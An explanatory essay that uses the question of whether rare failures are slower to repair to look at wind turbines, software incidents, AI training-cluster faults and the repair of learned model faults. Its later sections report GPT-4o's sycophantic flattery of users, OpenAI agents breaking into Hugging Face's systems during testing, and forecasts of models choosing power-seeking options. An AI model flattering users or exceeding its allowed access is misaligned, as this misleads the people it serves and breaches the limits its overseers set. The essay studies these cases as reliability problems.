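Walgern, Stratmann and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and O&M key performance indicators of onshore and offshore wind turbines*, analysed maintenance reports from 1,089 turbines in seven European countries. They counted an event as a failure only if technicians had to replace a component. At sea, these replacements took 2.7 hours on average. Smaller corrective jobs, such as tightening or cleaning, were about one and a half times as common and took about 1.5 hours. The average over both kinds of work is about two hours. If a manufacturer eliminated every small job, this average would rise by more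 than a third, even though the total time technicians spend on corrective work would fall by almost half.

Managers who judge their staff by average repair time give them a reason not to prevent easy failures. De Vesine and Luck, two engineers at the software company Datadog, warned in their talk *Incident Management Metrics That Matter* that this average creates perverse incentives when incidents are infrequent.

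### Which repairs people hear about

Suppose reliable and ordinary parts are equally hard to repair, and one repair in ten is an ordeal. In one year, reliable parts fail 100 times and ordinary parts 900 times. People retell all ten ordeals with reliable parts, which were supposed never to fail, but only a tenth of the 90 ordeals with ordinary parts and a hundredth of the easy repairs of both kinds of part. Someone listening to these stories would conclude that about nine in ten repairs of reliable parts are ordeals, compared with about half the repairs of ordinary parts, when the true figure for both is one in ten.

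The Morandi bridge and Crystal River 3 are famous cases because they ended so badly. They illustrate how a reliable part can become hard to repair, but they are not evidence of how often this happens.

Maintenance records can have the opposite bias. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), which considers maintenance by robots, points out that routine repairs are numerous and well measured, while a repair that nobody can finish may drop out of the data when the operator disposes of the machine. Crystal River's wall would have no repair time in such a database because nobody finished repairing it. If owners give up more often on parts that rarely fail, the records will make those parts look easier to repair than they are.

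### Parts made reliable because they are hard to reach

Engineers who know that a repair will be expensive have a good reason to spend money on preventing it. Undersea cables contain repeaters, which amplify the signal, and a ship has to lift a broken one from the seabed. Manufacturers therefore build repeaters to run for decades without maintenance. Repeaters rarely fail and take a long time to replace, but the slow repair is a reason for their reliability rather than a result of it. Anchors and fishing gear cause most of the damage to these cables, and these common faults are also slow to repair because they require a ship too.

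A survey of many kinds of equipment could therefore find that reliable parts take longer to repair, even if making a part more reliable never slows its repair.

### Telling the explanations apart

An investigator comparing similar parts, such as two makes of pump, would need records of every failure, including those where the repair was abandoned. Each record would need to show the part's age, the cause of the failure and how technicians reached the part. It should also list separately the time spent waiting, diagnosing the fault and working on the part.

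| Explanation | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Engineers eliminated the easy failures | Each kind of repair takes as long as before, but the mix has changed |
| People remember the disasters | The difference disappears when every failure is counted |
| Engineers improved the parts that were hard to reach | Repairs were already slow before the parts became reliable |
| Greater reliability makes repairs slower | The same repair takes longer on the more reliable part |

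If the last row is true, the records could also help explain why. If the difference in repair time disappears among parts that are equally easy to reach, that would suggest that parts that rarely fail take longer to repair because they are harder to reach. If the difference remains, the cause might be lack of practice or missing procedures.

### What the wind-turbine records show

Walgern and colleagues published failure rates and repair times for the main subsystems of offshore turbines. The rates are per megawatt of capacity per year. A thousand megawatt-years equals 200 five-megawatt turbines running for a year.

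| Offshore subsystem | Failures per 1,000 megawatt-years | Average repair time on site |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch system, which turns the blades | 164 | 3.3 hours |
| Control system | 127 | 2.7 hours |
| Power converter | 124 | 4.2 hours |
| Drive train | 92 | 7.6 hours |
| Low-voltage supply | 24 | 1.2 hours |
| Generator transformer | 8 | 4.3 hours |
| Telephone system | 6 | 0.9 hours |
| Personnel rescue systems | 2 | 1.4 hours |

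The transformer fits Adams's joke, since it seldom fails and takes a long time to repair. The rescue systems, the telephones and the drive train don't, and the drive train fails often and takes the longest to repair. The paper gives repair times for 26 named subsystems. The 13 that failed least often took 2.2 hours to repair on average, and the other 13 took 3.2 hours. The rank correlation between failure rate and repair time is about +0.6, which means that subsystems that failed more often tended to take longer to repair.

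These times run only from the technicians' arrival at the turbine to their departure, so they leave out travel, bad weather and waiting for spare parts or lifting equipment, which can take far longer. On land, a large crane can take a month or more to arrive and cost $150,000 to $400,000 to rent, according to *Wind Turbine Operation & Maintenance Issues* (2018) from NRECA, a trade association of American electricity cooperatives. At sea, replacing a gearbox or a blade requires a jack-up vessel, a ship that lowers legs to the seabed and lifts itself out of the water. About one offshore failure in 93 needed such a vessel. If each of those failures added a 30-day wait, the average delay over all failures would grow by nearly eight hours, which is almost three times the average repair time on site.

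Even so, adding those waits leaves the correlation at about +0.6. Only four subsystems had failures that needed a jack-up vessel, and three of them were among the 13 that failed most often.

Within a subsystem, however, rarer failures can be slower to repair. About one drive-train failure in ten needed the ship. Weight and height explain this pattern better than rarity does, because replacing a gearbox high above the sea would be a major operation even if gearboxes failed every month.

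The comparison between subsystems has a similar weakness, because complexity could make a subsystem both less reliable and slower to repair, and so hide a real effect in the opposite direction. A drive train has bearings, brakes, cooling and oil systems, and often a gearbox, so it has many more ways to fail and parts to take apart than a telephone. The turbine data count against a general rule that rarely failing parts are slower to repair, but they can't show how halving a gearbox's failure rate would affect its repair time.

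Comparing manufacturers would be a better test. One maker's offshore turbines failed 1.6 to 2.4 times as often per megawatt as those of the other three. The maintenance reports recorded when each job started and ended, which part it involved, and the turbine's make and commissioning date. An investigator could use them to check whether the same job took longer on the more reliable turbines. But the reports are confidential, and the published repair times are averaged by subsystem, not by manufacturer.

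Such a comparison would have to match turbines by age. In one turbine type that Walgern and colleagues followed, failures were frequent in the first years, low in years five to eight, and rose again from year nine. An old turbine may also have corroded bolts, which would slow a repair for reasons unrelated to the design.

The rarest failures provide the least data on repair times. The remote monitoring system has a published average repair time of 2.2 hours, but its failure rate implies only about three failures in 1,755 years of offshore turbine operation. If one of those repairs had taken several hours longer, the average could have doubled.

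### Why average repair time misleads

The average duration is a poor summary even when there are dozens of incidents. In software, most incidents are short and a few are extremely long, so the average depends heavily on whether the period includes one of the long ones.

In *Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021), a report for Google, Davidovič used simulations based on incidents from three companies to test whether the mean time to repair (MTTR) could reveal an improvement. The simulated improvement always shortened incidents by 10%, yet MTTR got worse in 38% of the simulations for Company A, 40% for Company B and 20% for Company C, according to Blameless' *What are MTTx metrics good for*. Slides published by USENIX, a computing association, show that Company C had the most data, with 609 incidents in 2019, compared with 173 and 103 for the others.

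*Measuring Incident Duration*, a later analysis, used a distribution modelled on Company B in which half the incidents last less than 70 minutes but one in 20 lasts more than nine hours. The mean is about 153 minutes, so a 10% improvement lowers it by about 15 minutes. But with 50 incidents before the change and 50 after, chance alone typically moves the difference between the two averages by almost an hour.

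*Measuring Incident Duration* then repeated the test by comparing the logarithms of the durations, a method better suited to such data. With 100 incidents in each group, the test detected a 10% improvement only about 8% of the time. Detecting it reliably required 4,000 incidents in each group, and a company with 100 incidents a year would need about 80 years to fill both groups. However, the test clearly detected a halving of the durations with 100 incidents in each group.

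The same method shows how much evidence a test of Adams's joke would need. Let σ measure the spread of the logarithms, which is 1.25 in this distribution. To have a 95% chance of detecting a k-fold difference in repair time, an investigator needs about

n ≈ 26 × (σ / ln k)²

repairs of each kind. A twofold difference needs about 85, and a tenfold difference needs only about eight, or perhaps ten to allow for the small sample. If reliable parts really took ten times as long to repair as comparable ordinary ones, a modest set of good records would reveal it. An effect of 10 or 20% could stay hidden for decades.

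An average also conceals how one long repair delays others. If a single crew handles random failures in turn, each failure waits on average

W = ρT(1 + c²) / (2(1 − ρ)),

where T is the average repair time, ρ is the share of time the crew is busy, and c² measures how much repair times vary relative to their average. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* uses this formula to show why a few jammed latches could dominate delays. Suppose the crew is busy half the time and the average repair takes two hours. With the moderate variation that planners often assume (c² = 1), failures wait two hours. If repair times varied as much as the software incidents above, they would wait nearly five.

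A failure that takes longer to repair is not necessarily more severe. VOID's *The Verica Open Incident Database*, which describes a public collection of software incident reports, found no correlation between how long incidents lasted and how severe they were, and argued for retiring MTTR. Companies choose which incidents to publish, so the collection may not represent all incidents. InfoQ reported that just over half the incidents collected by 2021 appeared to outsiders to have been resolved within two hours, but engineers may have kept working after service returned.

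*Measuring Incident Duration* agrees that organisations should stop using MTTR but recommends keeping the duration data, because records pooled from many organisations can show what one organisation's records cannot. That seems right for rare failures, which no single owner sees often enough to measure.

### Twenty years of online services

*Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025), which examined failure records from web, cloud and gaming services, allows a comparison between periods instead of parts. Today's web and cloud services fail less often than past web services did, but the median failure lasts about as long as it did 20 years ago. Long failures have become much shorter. The duration that only one failure in 20 exceeds is now between a tenth and a quarter of what it was.

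If rarer failures were always slower to repair, the durations should have grown. Eliminating the easy failures should also have made the durations longer. Engineers may have offset both effects with better tools and preparation, so the records don't rule out either effect. But they do show that failures can become rarer while the worst of them become shorter. Treynor and colleagues treat the frequency, scope and recovery time of outages as three separate things that engineers can improve.

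### A law, a tendency or a risk?

Rarer failures are not always slower to repair. In a typical data centre, only a percent or two of the hard drives fail each year, and a technician can replace a failed one in minutes because the drives are built as replaceable units. The turbine's drive train is also an exception, since it fails often and is slow to repair.

The evidence that rarer failures generally take longer to repair is weak. The turbine subsystems show the opposite pattern, and online services have become more reliable without longer outages. Neither set of records compares a part with a more reliable version of the same part, so a small or moderate tendency could still exist.

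The evidence best supports treating slower repair as a risk of rarer failures. Hard-to-reach parts, missing tests and lost practice have each slowed the repair of a rare failure in particular cases. How much they matter depends on decisions that owners can examine before anything breaks. Someone choosing between two pumps can't work out the repair time from the failure rate, but can ask the manufacturer how long it takes to remove each pump and when anyone last did it.

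## What does this mean for the computers that train and run AI models?

Failures stop a large AI training run several times a day, so engineers often replace parts and have automated the recovery. More rarely, a chip gives a wrong answer without reporting an error, and finding that chip can take days.

### How a training run recovers

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to predict the next piece of text. To train one, engineers divide the work among thousands of chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). At each step, groups of chips process different batches of text and calculate gradients, which indicate how to change each parameter to improve the predictions. The chips then combine their gradients, update the parameters and begin the next step together. Because each chip waits for the others, one failed chip can stop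 the whole run.

The software therefore saves a checkpoint at intervals. According to *MoFa* (2025), a checkpoint includes the parameters, the state of the program that updates them and the starting values for random numbers. After a failure, the software replaces the faulty machine, loads the last checkpoint and repeats the steps taken since it was saved.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. Of these, 419 were unexpected, and confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of them. People had to do significant manual work only three times, and the run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

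Frequent failures justify spending a lot on automation. If a GPU costs $2 an hour, stopping 16,000 of them for an hour costs $32,000. Software that saves an hour on each of 419 interruptions is then worth about $13 million, while the same saving on a fault that occurs six times is worth less than $200,000. The rule for access hatches applies to this software too.

Later runs have used more chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs lost only 3% to 5% of its time. The researchers also deliberately caused about 1,500 failures to test a tool that finds the server responsible when a job hangs. The tool picked the right server 97.8% of the time.

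### What an interruption costs

Let M be the average time between interruptions, τ the time between checkpoints, d the pause for each checkpoint and R the time to restart. A failure comes on average halfway between two checkpoints, so the chips have to repeat τ/2 of work. The share of time lost is about

d/τ + τ/(2M) + R/M,

as long as failures are far enough apart that one recovery usually finishes before the next failure.

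Suppose a run stops every three hours and takes ten minutes to restart. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, found that an older way of saving checkpoints paused training for about 13 seconds on 16,384 GPUs. Their method copies the data while the chips keep working, so it can save after every step while slowing training by about 0.9%. The last two rows of the table assume 20-second steps.

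| Checkpoints and restart | Saving | Repeated work | Restarting | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 minutes, 10-minute restart | 0.7% | 8.3% | 5.6% | 14.6% |
| Every 9 minutes, 10-minute restart | 2.4% | 2.5% | 5.6% | 10.5% |
| Every step, 10-minute restart | 0.9% | under 0.1% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Every step, 65-second restart | 0.9% | under 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.6% |

With the older method, the best interval between checkpoints is √(2dM), or about nine minutes. The same formula applies to the hospital's generator tests because a checkpoint, like a test, takes time whether or not anything has failed.

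Larger clusters fail more often. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a training run on 100,000 GPUs would stop every 18 minutes and take up to ten minutes to restart, leaving 44% of the time for training. They divided the GPUs into groups that each hold a full copy of the model, so that when one group fails, the others continue. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the pause after a failure to three minutes, which they calculate would raise the share of time spent training to 80%.

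The 18-minute estimate implies a higher failure rate per server as well as more chips. The 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. If each server holds eight GPUs, that rate would stop a 100,000-GPU run about every 50 minutes. For the run to stop every 18 minutes, each server would have to fail almost three times as often.

Google can also continue a run with fewer chips. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its report on a later family of models, says this cut the time lost per interruption from ten minutes or more to tens of seconds. The chips spent 93.4% of the run calculating. About half of the remaining time went on these quick adjustments, and the other half on the rare cases in which the adjustment failed.

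### Visible and invisible failures in one system

Wan and colleagues used records from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, to compare explicit failures, which come with a clear error message, with implicit ones, such as a job that hangs or produces strange results. In three months their system identified about 38,000 explicit failures and 6,000 implicit ones. They also measured how long two large training jobs took to resume after the system located the failure.

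| Symptom | Incidents in three months, all jobs | Average time to resolve, two large jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Error from the GPU's software (CUDA) | 19,968 | 93 seconds |
| Network error (InfiniBand) | 1,599 | 60 seconds |
| Operating system crash | 203 | 109 seconds |
| GPU memory error | 188 | 10 seconds |
| "Not a number" value | 148 | 4,289 seconds |
| GPU unavailable | 76 | 10 seconds |

A "not a number" value, or NaN, appears when a calculation has no valid result. NaN incidents were 135 times rarer than CUDA errors and took 46 times as long to resolve, which fits Adams's joke. But an unavailable GPU was rarer still, and the system dealt with it in ten seconds. In these records, resolution time depended more on how clearly a fault could be traced to its source than on how often it occurred. When a GPU is unavailable, it is clear which machine is faulty, while a NaN can come from bad data,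 a programming mistake or a faulty chip anywhere in the cluster.

Multiplying the two columns gives about 516 hours for CUDA errors and 176 hours for NaNs. The comparison is rough because the counts cover every job on the platform and the times cover only two, but it suggests that the common failures still take up more time in total.

ByteDance shortens diagnosis by sometimes treating a group of machines as one replaceable unit. When a training job hangs, the company's software may remove a whole group of eight machines without first identifying which are faulty, although usually only one or two are. In a 9,600-GPU job, this removes less than 1% of the GPUs, and engineers can test the removed machines later while training continues.

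### Chips that calculate wrongly

Programs generally assume that a processor's arithmetic is correct. Hardware checks catch many errors in memory and on the network, but some of a chip's circuits have no such protection. A defect there can cause silent data corruption, a wrong result with no error signal. This hidden failure does damage before anyone notices it, unlike a dead standby generator, which does no harm until it is needed.

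Two papers from 2021 drew attention to the problem in large data centres: *Silent data corruptions at scale*, by Dixit and colleagues at Meta, and *Cores that don't count*, by Hochschild and colleagues at Google. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, by Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), cites both for the observation that the errors come from defects in particular devices and appear only at certain temperatures or levels of use, so a chip can pass its factory tests and go wrong later.

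In training, one chip that silently corrupts data can affect all the others, because they combine their gradients at every step. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, describes such corruption as extremely rare but expected to affect training every week or two because the run was so large. Meta attributed six of Llama 3's 419 unexpected interruptions to silent corruption.

In the later 32,000-GPU job, Salpekar and colleagues attributed 37 of 678 interruptions to numerical problems or silent corruption. The engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million. The engineers worked out which server had held those parameters and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

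Ma and colleagues studied how such chips affect a model. A cloud provider lent them 15 servers that had failed its tests for silent corruption. The researchers trained identical models on each faulty server and a healthy one. Their software made every healthy server produce exactly the same result, so any difference had to come from the fault.

Most of the errors were small. On the worst server, the error in the gradients was at most 5.1% of their size. During training from scratch, the parameters on faulty and healthy servers slowly drifted apart. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts, looked the same on both, so an engineer who watched only the loss would not have noticed the problem. One server made no errors for the first 450 steps, but then its model drifted quickly too.

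Models with different parameters can be equally good. When the researchers gave an existing model further training on question-answering tasks, most of the faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy server's. Their answers differed no more than they would have if the training data had been shuffled differently. But on one server the loss jumped near the end of training on one task, and the finished model got every question wrong, compared with 91% right on the healthy server. Two other servers had similar jumps earlier in training, and their models recovered.

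The fault is hard to catch because checking for it can make the errors rarer. In these experiments, comparing results more often left the chips less busy, and less busy chips made fewer errors. One server that was wrong at every step in one experiment was almost never wrong in another with closer checks. Like the 737's rudder valve, it could pass an inspection and still be faulty. The experiments used one server at a time, so they don't show how much harm a single bad server does among thousands.

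### What detection costs

ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find a GPU with this kind of fault. Its engineers found that Nvidia's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of such faults, so they developed a way to replay the training job on small groups of machines. For example, 24 machines could form a grid of six rows and four columns, with each row and each column replaying the job separately. If the job goes wrong only in the fourth row and the second column, the faulty machine is the one in both. ByteDance applies the same principle to larger overlapping groups. The method works best when only one machine is faulty. Only 1.23% of failures in 19 large jobs required it.

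Operators can also look for bad chips before they spoil a run. Meta (2025) tests its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days during maintenance. By the formula for proof tests, a new defect would go unnoticed for about 22 to 30 days on average, even if the test always caught it. Meta therefore also runs tests alongside normal work. These last from milliseconds to seconds and cover the fleet in days. Google has built a self-test into the arithmetic unit of Ironwood, its newest training chip, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026). The test runs at the factory and again before a new chip starts work in a data centre.

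The best recent evidence on checking chips during training comes from *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, presented in July 2026. Its system, AEGIS, uses a lightweight check to flag possible corruption and a stricter one to confirm it. During 35 million GPU-hours of real training, AEGIS found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs, and slowed training by 0.86%.

That is one detected incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every five days on 16,000 GPUs. The slowdown used about 300,000 GPU-hours, or 17,000 per incident, which is roughly an hour of such a cluster's time. AEGIS therefore saves computing time overall if each incident would otherwise have wasted more than an hour of the whole cluster's time. That seems likely given the hours ByteDance and Meta spent on investigations, although training can sometimes continue during an investigation. The count leaves out any corruption that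 AEGIS missed.

Other methods have had smaller trials. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) describes a method that looks for suspicious changes to the parameters and repeats the latest training step when it finds one. This worked on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that errors did lasting damage in the part of the calculation that determines how much each word draws on the others, so its method repeats that part and checks the rest with less computation. The method slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%. The tests used models with about a billion parameters or fewer and artificial faults, which Ma and colleagues warn may differ from those of defective chips.

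### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

After training a model, a developer serves it, which means running many copies to answer users' requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made its Claude models' answers worse in August and September 2025. Claude runs on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each make needs its own software.

| Fault | What went wrong | Dates | Known extent |
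|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long ones | From 5 August; fix began 4 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | A wrong setting made unsuitable words or characters likely | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4; no share given |
| Compiler bug | The software sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | Late August to 12 September | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3; no share given |

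The routing fault worsened on 29 August, when engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. The corrupted output was easier to recognise because an English answer might contain a Thai word.

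The compiler bug had a longer history. In December 2024 engineers noticed that Claude occasionally dropped the most likely next word when running on Google's chips, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a second bug in a fast method of finding the most likely words. The second bug appeared only with certain models and groupings of requests, and it could come and go depending on whether debugging tools were on. The engineers eventually switched to a slower, exact method.

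Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their complaints from the usual ones. It didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its tests had missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited when engineers could read users' conversations, so they had trouble finding examples to study. The three faults produced different symptoms on different chips, which made the complaints look random.

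Small faults are hard to measure even with good tests. Suppose Claude normally answers 80% of test questions correctly, and a fault that affects 0.8% of requests halves its accuracy on those. The overall score falls by about a third of a percentage point. Engineers would need about 400,000 questions before the change and 400,000 after it to have a 95% chance of detecting that fall. If the fault affected 16% of requests, about 1,000 each time would be enough. A test that bypasses the normal routing would never detect a routing fault, however many questions it had. Anthropic said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users, and develop tests that better distinguish working software from broken software.

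### Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a new, similar wave of complaints the following spring to three changes in the software around the model. On 4 March 2026, the company reduced how long Claude reasoned by default, to shorten delays. On 26 March, it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude kept losing its reasoning for earlier actions. On 16 April, it told Claude to keep its answers short, which made it worse at programming.

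The reduction in reasoning was a deliberate choice that users disliked, so only the deletion was a bug in the ordinary sense. The deletion got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it from most of the staff who might have noticed. Finding the cause took more than a week. The instruction to write briefly had also passed weeks of testing before a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop.

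The changes affected different users at different times, so they again looked like a general decline. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported the complaints in Fortune on 14 April. By then, Anthropic had fixed the first two problems and hadn't yet introduced the third, which it reversed on 20 April.

### How well the comparison holds

Silent corruption comes closest to Adams's joke. Chips miscalculate so rarely that programmers leave out the checks, which makes a bad chip hard to find. But once engineers know which chip it is, they can replace it as easily as any other. A detector can therefore save days, while making the chips easier to reach would save no time.

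The serving faults fit this pattern less well. They began with changes to frequently updated software, and nothing suggests that a less reliable service would have been easier to diagnose. They do show how a tolerant system can hide a fault, as the hospital's second generator could. Anthropic is the only source for what happened inside the company, so outsiders can't check how much privacy rules and weak tests each contributed to the delay.

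Engineers can also return computers to an earlier state, which is another advantage over bridges and reactors. Nobody could undo the first cut in Crystal River's wall, but Anthropic could reverse a bad setting, and engineers can restart a training run from a checkpoint. This works only if someone knows when the trouble started, because a checkpoint saved after a chip began to miscalculate contains the damage too. Google says that in earlier runs it sometimes had to repeat many training steps because they might have been corrupt.

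Anthropic's engineers could also fix all these serving faults without retraining Claude, because the mistakes were in the software and settings around the model. If a model learns something wrong in training, every copy has the same fault, and restarting a server won't remove it.

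## Can a trained AI model be inspected and repaired when it rarely fails?

Engineers can read, copy or change any of a model's parameters in seconds, but a learned fault such as flattery or inventing references has no separate part they can replace, as a mechanic would replace a worn pump. Training adjusts billions of parameters together, and each response depends on a large share of them. Changing the parameters that contribute to flattery will therefore usually change other responses too.

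Learned faults can also be intermittent. Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, so the same request can get a good answer 999 times and a bad one the next time.

### Looking for a one-in-a-million fault

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million responses and produces 100 million responses a day. Users will get about 100 dangerous answers a day. A developer who tried 10,000 prompts before release had about a 1% chance of seeing even one. By the 3/n rule, the developer would need three million responses without a dangerous answer to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million.

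A test that long would be impractical for a single pump, but a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. If each response costs a cent to produce and check, three million cost $30,000. Checking the responses is harder than producing them. Nobody can read three million, so another program has to grade them. If the grader wrongly flags one good response in 1,000, the developer will have to find about three dangerous answers among about 3,000 false alarms.

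In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict rare failures from much smaller tests. They measured each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces a specified bad response, even if it didn't produce one during the test. Testers can estimate this probability by running the query many times, or calculate it directly from the model's word probabilities if they are looking for one exact response.

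A query's elicitation probability is its chance of producing the bad response, and Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −ln Q(n) roughly follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by about the same factor. They estimate this factor from the ten riskiest test queries and use it to extrapolate to larger n. For example, if one test query in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of producing the bad response and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance, the factor is 0.75.

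| Number of queries, n | −ln Q(n) | Chance for the riskiest query, Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.91 | 5.4% |

Even if the developer saw no bad responses in the test, they can expect a million queries to include one that produces a bad response about once every 18 times it is asked.

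The researchers tested the method on generated requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, it was that close 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by factors of thousands, though mostly for very small probabilities. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they reassure the developer, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

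The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose a harmful option, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions under different standing instructions. These forecasts were off by five percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no instruction in the test had made the harmful option the more likely choice. Developers most need a forecast in those cases.

All these forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same mix as the real ones. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt their requests and that users find new uses for a model. Testers must also specify the bad behaviour in advance, so they can't use the method to predict a fault that nobody has thought of. They can make the test queries more realistic by basing them on real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's most capable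 models, includes forecasts from simulations of how the company uses Codex, its programming tool, internally.

### Filters and instructions

The easiest repairs don't change the model itself. Developers can add a filter, a separate program that blocks certain requests or responses, or change the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. They can then repeat the requests that caused the failure, and run ordinary requests to check whether anything else has changed.

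A filter for a rare fault blocks mostly good responses unless it is extremely accurate. If it wrongly blocks one good response in 1,000, in the example above it will stop 100,000 harmless answers a day to catch 100 dangerous ones. Instructions can also have side effects. When Anthropic told Claude to keep its answers short, the instruction made Claude worse at programming.

Filters and monitors outside the model can still stop serious harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while being tested on their hacking ability. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. It has since strengthened those safeguards and also trained its next model to respect security restrictions more reliably.

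### Rolling back GPT-4o

Developers can also restore an earlier version of the model. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

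According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

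OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night engineers changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems. They replaced the whole model, so they didn't need to know which parameters were responsible, much as technicians can swap a power supply without repairing the circuit inside.

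A rollback is easy to check because the old version has already been in use. The main drawback is that users lose the update's improvements, which in this case were meant to include better use of memory and more recent information. OpenAI could recover quickly because the fault was new and common enough to notice within two days. A fault that appears once in a million responses might go unnoticed for months, and by then several earlier versions might have it too.

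### Editing the parameters

Engineers can try to change only the parameters behind a particular mistake. In one common approach, they treat part of the model as a matrix W that turns an input pattern into an output pattern. Suppose the pattern k represents the Eiffel Tower, and Wk leads the model to say "Paris". To make the model say "Rome", they choose an output v that leads to "Rome" and replace W with

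W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

The new matrix gives W′k = v, as intended. But for any other input x, the output changes by

(v − Wk) × (kᵀx) / (kᵀk).

This change is zero only if x has no overlap with k. If the pattern for the Louvre overlaps with the Eiffel Tower's by 20%, the output for the Louvre also shifts by 20% of the full change. Practical methods choose edits that disturb ordinary text as little as possible, but models store many concepts in overlapping patterns, so engineers can't rule out side effects. They have to test the model by asking about the edited fact in different words, then about related facts, then unrelated ones.

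Finding where a model seems to store a fact may not help with the repair. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that a popular method of locating facts didn't help predict which layer was best to edit. By contrast, a mechanic who finds the faulty part of a machine usually knows where to work.

### Further training

Most learned faults, such as sycophancy, are habits rather than single facts, and developers usually try to correct them with further training. They show the model better responses or grade the responses it produces, and software adjusts the parameters to make the better responses more likely.

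In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could design training that reduces known faults in AI models. They chose ten faults, including sycophancy, deception, made-up claims and social bias, and gave each to a team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on small models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. Each attempt had about half an hour on one GPU, and a team could work for up to 48 hours.

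The researchers scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. Raising a benchmark score from 60% to 80%, for example, closes half the gap. For each fault, they combined the results from several benchmarks using a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one benchmark fails to improve. This made it harder for an agent to succeed by fixing only one narrow version of the fault.

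For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further tests worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and reduced the faults in almost all the longer simulated conversations. On the seven faults for which human researchers had proposed repairs, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. That comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods and the 28 humans could not. The best of about 150 noisy scores also tends to look better than it is.

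A fault described as mitigated can still be mostly present. In two of the experiments on sycophancy, the full team of agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

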